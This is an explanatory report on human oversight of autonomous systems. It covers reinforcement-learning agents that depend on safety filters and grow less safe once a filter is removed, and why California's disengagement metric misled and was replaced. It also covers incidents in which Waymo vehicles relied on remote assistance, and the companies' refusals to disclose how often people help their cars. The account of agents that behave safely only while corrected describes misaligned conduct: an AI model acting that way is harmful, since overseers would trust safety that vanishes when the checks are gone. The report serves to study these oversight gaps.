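Agents trained with the penalty but no filter reached 91.9%, so the filter added little to what the agents learned, although it did keep them safe during training. The gap was wider when their movement was randomly disturbed, at 91.7% with both filter and penalty and 87.6% with the penalty alone. The task also favoured penalties, because an agent could succeed by staying away from obstacles, without knowing how to recover from trouble. The penalty also reflected how unsafe each proposed movement was, which is much more information than a car gets when a driver takes the wheel.

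How well an agent performs without a safety filter can depend heavily on how much it was penalised for being corrected during training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) trained simulated drones to fly a figure of eight while a filter corrected unsafe actions, with penalties proportional to the size of each correction. The maximum score was 250. With a penalty weight of 1, the drones averaged 214.1 with the filter and 31.2 without it. With a weight of 10, they averaged 210.7 both with and without the filter, though their scores varied much more without it. A developer who compared only the filtered scores would choose the weight of 1 and get a drone that could hardly fly the course without the filter.

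Drones trained with neither filter nor penalties scored 222.1 when tested without the filter, but they broke safety limits in 82.8% of their training steps, compared with about 0.2% for drones trained with the filter. Their higher score may be partly due to breaking those limits, since the figure of eight extended slightly beyond the permitted area. Drones from every training method broke limits when tested without the filter, though less often if they had trained with larger penalties. An agent can therefore keep its score after oversight is removed and still become less safe.

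Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) compared more variants in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using ten random starting points for each variant, and tested every agent with and without its filter. Some agents received no information about corrections, some received a penalty for them, and some learned from the filter's action as if it were their own. The table shows the results for docking in two dimensions with a filter that makes small, early corrections, next to those of the other two experiments.

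| Experiment | How training treated corrections | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, reaching a goal | Agent never learns of them | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| | Penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, drone (score out of 250) | Penalty, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| | Penalty, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| | Penalty, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| | Penalty, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |
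| Hamilton and colleagues, docking | Agent never learns of them | 95.7% | 23.2% |
| | Penalty | 93.3% | 79.7% |
| | Agent trained on the corrected action | 0% | 0% |

Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes come to depend on a filter, and that this varied with the task, the filter and the random starting point. One filter handed control to a backup program only when the agent was about to leave a predefined safe region. Agents that trained with this filter and no penalty docked successfully 85.3% of the time with it and 83.2% without it. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that late intervention lets agents explore more and collect more varied data, which fits the advantage of late takeovers that Zhong and colleagues found for a simulated car. But late intervention did not always prevent dependence. Another filter also intervened only at the last moment, based on a prediction of whether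 the backup program could still rescue the spacecraft. Agents trained with that filter docked successfully 92.0% of the time with it and 34.1% without it.

The complete failure of training on the corrected action probably has more to do with the learning algorithm than with the idea of learning from corrections. These agents used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy using actions the policy has just chosen. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that such algorithms have to record the action the policy proposed, while algorithms that can learn from other sources can record the filter's action instead. Hamilton and colleagues also tried soft actor-critic, which can learn from other sources. On the pendulum, it learned from corrected actions without becoming dependent, but on the docking tasks it mostly failed whatever the treatment, so the comparison is not very informative.

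The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that when a filter replaces the action a policy proposes, the agent use the executed action to estimate how good actions are. Otherwise, the estimate credits the proposed action with the results of the filter's action. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, instead had a simulated drone copy human corrections as it learned to land. This took 32% less data on average than full demonstrations.

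Papers from 2026 differ in whether they remove the filter after training. *HULK* (2026) trains a humanoid robot with a filter and a penalty, then removes both, and acknowledges that the robot then has no formal safety guarantee. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the filter has to stay if training guarantees only the filtered action. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots learn to "cooperate with the filter" and continue to use the same one.

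*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, with a sufficiently permissive safety filter, an agent can eventually perform as well as if it had been trained to account for the safety rules, even without any information about the filter. The proof assumes that the same filter remains in place after training. This is reasonable when the filter is a program that checks every action, but not when it is a human driver, who may be looking at a phone.

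### When stopping an agent helps it learn

Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo′ States Mo′ Problems*, argue that interruptions can help an agent learn. Most tasks require only a small part of the possible states, and time spent exploring the rest is largely wasted. They therefore identify the states that an expert visits and trigger an emergency stop whenever the agent leaves them. The stop ends the attempt, and the agent receives no further reward before starting again.

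They prove that this need not cost much. Let each of T steps earn between 0 and 1, and let v(s) be the probability that the expert visits state s at some point during an attempt. Then

reward(expert) − reward(best policy under the stop) ≤ T × (sum of v(s) over the excluded states)

If the expert never visits the excluded states, the sum is zero, and the best policy under the stop is at least as good as the expert. If the excluded states have a total probability of 0.001 and an attempt lasts 1,000 steps, the loss is at most one point out of a possible 1,000.

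Ainsworth and colleagues tested the stop on a small grid world with slippery ice. When they excluded the half of the states that the expert was least likely to visit, two algorithms learned far more quickly, with only a slight loss in final performance. In another test, a simulated cheetah had to learn to run. Without the stop, many agents got stuck with poor methods, such as flipping onto their backs and scooting along. The stop ruled these out, and the agents trained with it learned sooner and ended up running faster.

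The guarantee still holds without the stop, because both rewards in the formula are measured in the full environment. Any policy earns at least as much there without the stop as with it. An agent that leaves the marked-out region earns no further reward if the stop is on, and its further reward can't be negative if the stop is off.

This argument holds only if the stop is at least as bad for the agent as anything that could happen afterwards. It fails if the agent loses 100 points for a crash and none for a stop. The formula also describes the best policy available under the stop, which a real learner may not find, and it assumes that removing the stop changes nothing else in the environment.

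Under these conditions, the agent has a strong reason to stay in situations it can handle. A driver's takeover usually gives a car no such reason, because the trip continues and may go better than it would have if the driver had not intervened. To get the benefit that Ainsworth and colleagues describe, a manufacturer would have to count takeovers as failures during training.

Even then, the agent would learn to avoid the excluded states without learning what to do in them. If it leaves the permitted region on one trip in 1,000, its average score will barely drop, but on that trip it will be in states it has never practised in. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest using the stop to speed up early training, then training the agent in the full environment, or gradually enlarging the permitted region.

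## What do self-driving cars' disengagement records show?

Researchers can't run such controlled experiments with real cars on public roads, but California has a large public record of people taking over from self-driving cars. From 2014 until 2026, companies testing self-driving cars on the state's public roads had to report their disengagements every year to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the test permits.

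### What a record contains

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in force from September 2014, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For cars with nobody at the wheel, it was a deactivation needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

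For each disengagement, the company recorded the type of road and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it. It also described the circumstances in plain language, including any construction, bad weather or collision, and listed each car's monthly mileage in autonomous mode. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) points out that these mileages and the exact dates of disengagements allow fairly sophisticated analysis of a fleet's reliability.

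A disengagement record might state that a test driver took control on a freeway because cones closed a lane, but the company did not have to report what the car had been about to do.

The definition also left room for judgement. It covered takeovers that safety required, but California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) for the replacement rules describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The Robot Report, a trade publication, notes that each company decided for itself what counted. One company might report a case where the driver took the wheel at the first warning sign, while another might leave it out because the car had not yet done anything wrong.

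The disengagement reports left out a great deal of driving. California DMV's press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists driving in simulation, on private roads and in other states among the exemptions. Systems below Level 3 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, were also exempt. These systems only assist a person who is still responsible for the driving, so the reports don't include cases where Tesla owners switch off Autopilot before a difficult corner.

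Deployment, meaning operation outside a testing programme under a separate permit, was also exempt, which left out a lot of driving. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing. All companies together reported 4,498,066 test miles for the year to November 2024, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

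### The figures for 2025

The February 2026 release covers more than 9 million test miles, driven from December 2024 to November 2025. About 4.2 million of these were driverless, so a test driver could have taken over during only about 5 million.

Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a campaign group's press release, takes figures for three companies from the DMV's data:

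| Company and reporting year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles between disengagements, down from 2,044. Consumer Watchdog concludes that the cars were unable to go 700 miles without human intervention, but if disengagements came at random, about one stretch in three would be longer than that. The decline is too large to be chance. The software may have got worse, or Nuro may have moved its testing to harder streets, tried out newer software or told its drivers to step in sooner.

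Comparing companies is even riskier. In the table, Zoox looks three times as good as Waymo, but its figure rests on 20 events. With so few, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies choose different vehicles, routes and testing strategies, so a disengagement rate reflects the conditions of the test as well as the system.

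Even comparing one company's figures over time can be misleading. Claims Journal reported in 2020 that Waymo had averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement in 2019. At the time, its ride service near Phoenix had around 1,500 paying users, and its cars usually carried safety drivers. By September 2025 it was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California, yet its average had risen by only 45%. This may be because the statistics exclude driving once it is good enough for deployment, while test drivers move on to new places and software.

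### Who takes over, where and why

Most published analyses of the reports cover the early years and describe cars that companies have since replaced or updated many times. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reviews several of them. In one, test drivers started 80% of the disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or they didn't trust the car enough to wait. Another found that automatic disengagements became rarer while drivers kept taking over at a high rate.

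*Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) summarises a regression study that also found humans more likely than the system to start a disengagement, though the system's share had risen slightly over time. The studies cover different periods and mixes of companies, which may explain why their trends differ.

Much of the record therefore consists of drivers' judgements. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) nevertheless defines a disengagement as a failure that requires a human to take over. Under that definition, if a cautious driver takes the wheel before every set of roadworks, each takeover counts as a failure, even if the car could have driven through the roadworks itself.

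The reported causes have a similar weakness. In an early report on 63 disengagements, Waymo attributed 62 to its technology, according to The Robot Report. The largest group, 19 cases, consisted of "unwanted" manoeuvres by the car. From that label, readers can tell that someone objected to what the car did, but not what went wrong in the software. Another 16 were perception discrepancies, 13 involved hardware, 9 involved software, and 5 involved wrong predictions of what other road users would do.

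*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reports very different causes. It examined 41 disengagements connected with crashes, using reports from 2015 to 2019. Operators had started 19 of them as a precaution, and 16 were reactions to a reckless road user nearby. None resulted from a fault in the car's perception, hardware or software. Crashes are an unusual sample, but labels may also explain part of the contrast. The DMV required no standard terms for causes, so the researchers devised their own categories. They also found that some disengagements in the crash reports were missing from the annual disengagement reports.

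The regression study found disengagements more likely on local roads than on expressways. This is consistent with people taking over where driving is complicated, but it could also reflect where the companies tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the data do not record the types of road the cars drove on. The reports give the road type for each disengagement but not the miles driven on each type, so they can't be used to calculate how often drivers take over per mile of city street.

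### How miles per disengagement can rise without any gain in skill

The reports omit mileage by road type and, more generally, how often the cars encountered each situation. Suppose a company reports 50 takeovers at roadworks. If its cars passed 60 sets of roadworks that year, the system handled only about 10 by itself, but if they passed 6,000, it handled nearly all of them. In the notation used earlier, the reports count the takeovers in a state s but not the visits to it, so we can't use them to calculate the human's share of control, h(s), or the system's own-control experience.

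The reports also don't show whether a takeover was necessary. A company can simulate what its car would have done next, but the rule did not require it to do so or to publish the result.

Miles per disengagement can be a poor measure of the software's skill. In a hypothetical example, a test fleet drives 100,000 miles a year and has disengagements only at roadworks. When drivers don't take over early, the software makes a dangerous mistake at one set of roadworks in five, and this rate never changes. In the first year, the fleet passes 1,000 sets of roadworks. Drivers take over early at 900 of them and let the car try the other 100. It makes a mistake at 20 of these, and the drivers then take over late. The fleet therefore has 920 disengagements, or one every 109 miles.

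The company could then move most of its testing to freeways, where its cars would encounter only 200 sets of roadworks. Or its drivers could become less cautious and take over early at half of the roadworks instead of nine in ten.

| | Roadworks passed | Early takeovers | Left to the car | Late takeovers after a mistake | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 20 | 109 |
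| Easier routes | 200 | 180 | 20 | 4 | 543 |
| More tolerant drivers | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 100 | 167 |
| Both changes | 200 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 833 |

With both changes, miles per disengagement rise almost eightfold, although the software handles roadworks as badly as before. If only the drivers become more tolerant, the figure rises by half while the car makes five times as many dangerous mistakes on the road. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that disengagements may become rarer as drivers come to trust a car, even if the system stays the same. The software gets more practice, though, and if the company trains on it, the drivers' greater trust might eventually be justified.

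The figure can also barely change when the software improves. Suppose the software learns to handle roadworks perfectly, but routes and drivers stay as they were in the first year. The 20 late takeovers disappear, the 900 early ones remain, and the average rises from 109 miles to 111.

Publishing disengagement rates may also change how drivers behave. In 2020 Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, told a reporter that judging companies by these rates creates an "odd incentive", because drivers feel under pressure when deciding whether to take over.

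### What replaced the reports

The California DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, which its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls the most comprehensive in the nation. The rules ended disengagement reporting, which the *Final Statement of Reasons* says "did not provide meaningful safety insights". As late as April 2025, a draft would have required monthly disengagement reports, according to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*. Instead of disengagements, companies now report system failures, immobilisations and hard braking, along with miles driven and crashes.

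A "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure" is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. During testing, a company must report such a failure when the test driver takes over in response. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) has fields for the date, time and coordinates, and for one or more of nine causes, including construction. The coordinates have four decimal places, so they are precise to roughly 11 metres. Under the old rule, a company could give the location as just "street". Researchers with access to these reports could check whether failures cluster at a particular junction or set of roadworks.

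But a driver who takes the wheel on seeing the first roadworks sign is not responding to a malfunction, so the company has nothing to report. It is less clear whether the company must report a takeover that happens because the software steers towards the cones. The company could report degraded performance caused by construction, or it could argue that the software made a poor choice without malfunctioning.

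An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and a person at the scene or a remote driver has to retrieve it or drive it away. These reports are valuable because they show outcomes that a test driver on board would usually have prevented. Companies must state how long the car stood still, what they tried before someone drove it, and whether it was blocking emergency vehicles or standing on rail tracks. The reports don't count a car that gets going again after advice from remote staff, or one that drives into a closed lane and out again without stopping.

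Hard braking is the only one of the three that directly records something the system did while in control. A test company must report any braking that exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), and must name the type of object that triggered it. The record doesn't show whether braking was right, since a car may brake hard for a child or for a harmless plastic bag. The rule covers only roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, which excludes many city streets. It also covers only braking in autonomous mode, so an event doesn't count if the driver takes over and then brakes.

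An early takeover by a test driver may therefore not appear in any of the three measures, because nothing has malfunctioned, the car is not driverless, and the system has not braked. Frequent early takeovers made a company look bad under the old rule, but they can make it look good under the new one because they prevent some of the failures and hard braking that it would otherwise have to report.

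This matters when a company wants to remove its drivers. Before testing an ordinary-sized car without a driver, the company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with one. Those miles would count even if its drivers took over at every set of roadworks. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and the DMV can ask for further information. Either step could reveal this gap in testing, but only if someone thinks to look for it.

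The new rules also cover deployed cars, for which companies never had to file disengagement reports. According to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), deployed driverless services must report immobilisations every quarter. Companies with deployed Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but need a person ready to take over, must report system failures. Hard braking must be reported only during testing.

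### Was it right to drop them?

Companies had wanted the change for years. In 2020 Waymo argued that disengagements gave no relevant insight into what its system could do, and Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt called it a myth that they showed whether a car was ready for commercial use. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, argued in its comments on the 2025 draft that the measure had no standard meaning, included routine events and could discourage safety drivers from stepping in early. The DMV agreed with the industry that the other measures were more closely related to safety.

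Others have defended the reports or called for more reporting. When Claims Journal covered the dispute in 2020, the reports were the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States. Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer, thought some of the companies' objections were valid but others were "disingenuous", because the companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. Pete Kelly of the research firm LMC Automotive wanted clearer rules on when drivers should take over and fuller descriptions of what the car was doing. The California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, a bill from the 2023–2024 session, would have required manufacturers to report disengagements alongside collisions and traffic violations.

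The companies are right that miles per disengagement is a poor measure of safety, but that is a stronger reason to stop publishing or quoting the average than to stop collecting the records. Precautionary takeovers are weak evidence of how often a car fails, but they are the best public evidence of where it gets no practice. The DMV could have kept collecting the records and made them more useful by requiring exact locations and asking how often cars passed similar places without help.

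San Francisco's county transportation authority asked that companies break down their mileage by area, type of road and time of day, which would have allowed fairer comparisons between easy and difficult driving. The DMV agreed that this detail would be valuable for measuring safety but did not require it, though it can request the data from individual companies.

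## What happens when a driverless vehicle's human help is late, missing or wrong?

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over, so it relies on remote assistance. The vehicle sends a question or a proposed plan to a staff member elsewhere, who replies.

### How remote assistance works

In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied that remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, can advise a lorry on situations such as an unusual road closure. The lorry acts on the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so.

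Most of the other companies described similar arrangements. When a Motional car encounters unfamiliar traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and proposes a plan, which an agent can approve or replace with another path. Tesla goes further by letting its staff drive a car remotely, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort.

Waymo's cars request help in ambiguous situations, sometimes even when they could confidently proceed without it. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, an answer takes seconds on average, and the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before the answer arrives. If so, the software gets more practice with remote assistance than with a driver who takes the wheel. Waymo could also find out which requests were unnecessary by having its agents answer even after the car has decided, then comparing their answers with the car's decisions.

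A company can also train its software on its remote agents' answers. Motional told Markey that plans its agents review can become training data. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were about getting round unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026, the share was about 6%, which Motional attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. The share could also have fallen because other kinds of request increased, and Motional gave no totals, but a drop this large is what one would expect if the software had learned to handle a situation where people used to help.

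### When no answer comes

If a vehicle can't go on and no help arrives, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state such as being parked at the roadside. Aurora's lorries are supposed to pull off the freeway if nobody responds. A Waymo car that loses contact is supposed to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

But a stopped car can still block traffic. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that the SAE standard should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In his view, a car that waits for help in a busy lane, where a human driver would not stop, arguably belongs in Level 3, which relies on a person to take over. Waymo classes its cars as Level 4, which does not rely on a person to take over.

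*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, points out that the fallback also assumes the car can reach a safe place without advice. A car that needs advice to cross a junction may also need it to get out of the junction. Waymo told Markey what its cars do when the connection fails, but not how long a car with a good connection will wait for a busy agent.

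### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark along major roads. Police directed traffic by hand, and the city's emergency managers advised residents to stay at home. Images from that day appeared to show Waymo cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes, some of them blocking others.

Waymo gave its account three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. It had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation first. With so many signals out at once, these requests backed up, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended its service in the area, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves.

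The cars may have lacked the skill to cross alone, they may have asked for confirmation more often than they needed to, or Waymo may have had too few people to answer. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but Waymo did not say how many of those crossings followed a confirmation, or how often a car got stuck. Some junctions were harder than an ordinary four-way stop because traffic had jammed them or an officer was waving drivers through.

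Waymo blames its cars' habit of checking with staff. It introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and kept them as the fleet grew. The checks had worked in smaller outages, when staff could keep up, so Waymo had little reason to find out whether the cars still needed them.

After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark signals "more decisively". If the cars now cross safely with fewer requests, the checks were largely unnecessary, but if they make more bad decisions, staff had been making up for the cars' lack of skill. For now, the best-supported explanation for so many requests is that the cars routinely asked for checks, but the requests held up traffic only because there weren't enough people to answer them.

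### Why help runs out all at once

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for every 43 cars. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds:

70 agents × 2 requests a minute = 140 requests a minute

3,000 cars ÷ 140 requests a minute ≈ 21 minutes

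A queue therefore grows once each car asks, on average, more than about once every 21 minutes.

On an ordinary day, this might be more than enough. If each car asked once an hour, independently of the others, staff would receive 50 requests a minute on average. The number would vary randomly, but it would seldom exceed 70 and would practically never reach 140.

In a blackout, hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once. Because they run the same software, they tend to need help in the same situations, so their requests are correlated. Cars that stop to wait can block others, which may then need help too. Smith notes that a power cut can also bring down the wireless networks that carry the requests.

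Suppose a blackout affects 1,000 cars, all 70 agents work on them, and each car stands still until an agent answers it.

| Driving time between one car's requests | Requests a minute if no car had to queue | Time to get an answer | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 17 | 30 seconds | 8 |
| 10 minutes | 95 | 30 seconds | 48 |
| 5 minutes | 182 | 2.1 minutes | 300 |
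| 2 minutes | 400 | 5.1 minutes | 720 |

When the cars request help every 2 minutes instead of every 10, the number of stopped cars rises fifteenfold, to 720. Doubling the staff would cut that to 440, but so would having the cars drive twice as long between requests. We therefore can't tell from the size of the San Francisco jam whether Waymo had too few staff or its cars requested help too often. Reducing the requests is probably cheaper, but it is safe only if the cars can drive safely without that help.

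Delays also depend on how a company manages its queue of requests. Smith has seen driverless-car companies with poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, and he suggests that these can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. A stuck car that is blocking five others, for instance, should get its answer first. Zoox, which runs driverless taxis, told Markey that it monitors its agents' workload in real time and can bring in more agents or reduce the number of cars available.

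As the software improves, a company may become less prepared for a surge in requests for help. Waymo told Markey that its cars need help less often per mile than they used to, and that its staffing will change accordingly. It plans staffing using its records of requests by city and time of day, along with expected trips and mileage. If staff numbers follow everyday demand, a fleet that seldom needs help will have few people in reserve when hundreds of cars need it at once.

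Markey's office was more concerned about transmission delays. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from those abroad. Such delays matter a great deal when someone is steering a car remotely, but very little when a stationary car has already waited several minutes for advice.

### A wrong answer

Help can also arrive promptly and be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required drivers to wait. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan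 answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and there was no crash.

The car was doing the right thing until it got help. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office thinks this case casts doubt on that. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But a car asks a factual question only when it is unsure, so it is harder for it to reject the answer. Waymo could require stronger evidence before a car abandons a safe stop, since waiting a little longer for a school bus has almost no downside.

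Markey's office also wondered whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, but the stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a delay of a fraction of a second is an unlikely explanation.

Waymo cars had also passed school buses because of a software change unrelated to remote staff. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to an August 2025 release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. A car would stop for a school bus, determine that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to make room. Police had issued 12 citations by the time Waymo finished updating its fleet in mid-November.

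In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Video from a school bus shows that a car drove past the bus, but not whether the car's software or a remote agent misjudged the situation. These two failures need different remedies, so investigators need the record of the questions the car sent and the answers it received.

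### Closed lanes and hand signals

A car requests help only if it detects something unusual. If it fails to recognise roadworks, as Waymo's cars may have done in the incidents behind the June 2026 recall, it won't request help with them.

Waymo's remedy was new software that recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it may be in one. The company also made more remote assistance available to cars that enter these zones, according to the recall report filed with NHTSA. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

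Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software so that its cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites the recall notice and reports that three days later, three more cars drove into freeway lanes closed off with cones.

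The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman attributes the ban to "recurring incursions" by Waymo vehicles into active construction zones, despite the restrictions and corrective measures introduced after the May incidents. A Waymo car had also tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars weave across all lanes to hold traffic back. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action.

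Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November, it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles but did not yet have a final remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

A second recall, filed the same day, concerned junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Claims Journal reports that Waymo had already completed the software update on 6 November.

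Neither the recall reports nor the DMV's stated reasons link any of these failures to earlier human help. Waymo's test drivers may have habitually taken over at freeway roadworks, or remote staff may have guided cars around them, but no public record shows whether they did. Establishing a link would require data on how often the cars went through freeway roadworks and how often a person drove or made the decision there.

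These situations may simply be hard, even without any habit of human takeover. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argues that driving is partly social, and that people get past a broken traffic light or a police officer's improvised roadblock by reading one another's intentions. That would explain why hand signals and traffic breaks cause difficulty. It less convincingly explains why a car would drive between cones into a closed lane, where it needs to recognise a barrier rather than a person's intentions.

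The roadworks failures often came in groups, both in the spring and on 9 November. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same place, just as they can all send remote staff the same query in a blackout. But when cars make a mistake without sending a query, staff may not find out until several have driven into the roadworks.

The freeway ban protects construction workers, but it covers testing as well as passenger service, so Waymo can't practise self-driving through roadworks on Californian freeways, even with a test driver on board. Until the ban ends, Waymo will have to demonstrate improvement using simulation, closed courses or freeways in other states.

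### How often do people help?

Despite these failures, Waymo has a strong overall crash record. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says its cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas, over its first 127 million driverless miles. Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

A fleet can have a record like that and still be bad at something it rarely encounters. The 11 closed-lane incidents happened within 40 days, or about one every 2 million miles at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in February. But if the cars had come across only 50 closed lanes in that time, they would have failed at more than one in five.

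The cars also had remote help available while they built up their crash record, so the record measures the cars and their human helpers together. Outsiders can't separate the two without knowing how often people help, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey.

Aurora replied only that the frequency varies. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, wrote that its rate keeps changing and that companies' figures aren't comparable, so publishing them could mislead people. Nuro argued that giving the details Markey wanted could create security vulnerabilities or reveal confidential information. Tesla left the question out of its reply and cited trade secrets.

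Waymo also called the figures a trade secret and argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests without human help. This is a fair point, since a car that often requests help but never needs it is more capable than one that rarely requests help but can't proceed without it. However, Markey had also asked for the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would have addressed the company's objection.

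Outsiders can only roughly estimate from the staffing figures how often agents answer requests. If 70 agents spent every minute answering requests that took 30 seconds each, they could answer 8,400 an hour. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet drives about 24,000 miles an hour, so on these assumptions agents answer at most one request every three miles, and the true rate could be a hundredth of that.

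Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. But a low average rate of help would not be very reassuring either, because Waymo's average for 2025 could have looked excellent even with the San Francisco blackout included. Companies would do better to publish figures for each kind of situation, showing how often a human's answer changed what the car did and how long cars waited at the busiest times.

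## What has research on autopilot handovers found?

When an aircraft's autopilot reaches a limit and switches itself off, the pilots have to fly at once, because they can't stop and wait for advice as a driverless taxi in difficulty usually can. Aviation has decades of experience with this kind of handover, and road researchers have measured how drivers cope with similar ones.

### Why autopilots disconnect

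A conventional autopilot follows rules written by engineers and does not learn. The rules compare a measurement, such as altitude, with a target and move the control surfaces to reduce the difference. Rules tuned for ordinary flight may do harm when the aircraft is steeply banked or close to a stall, where the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The rules also fail when the measurements are wrong. Designers therefore make the autopilot disconnect when the aircraft pitches or banks beyond set limits, or when its sensors disagree too much.

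Certification also limits when autopilots can be used, because a manufacturer must show that the autopilot is safe in all the conditions it is approved for. An airline captain interviewed for *Autonomous flight cycles and extreme landings of airliners* (Baomar and Bentley, 2021) explained that pilots may land in crosswinds up to a demonstrated limit, such as 38 knots, and that the limit for autopilots is lower. Pilots are also instructed to step in early. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, cites Airbus A330 procedures that require pilots to disconnect an automatic system if it does something unexpected and they can't immediately tell why.

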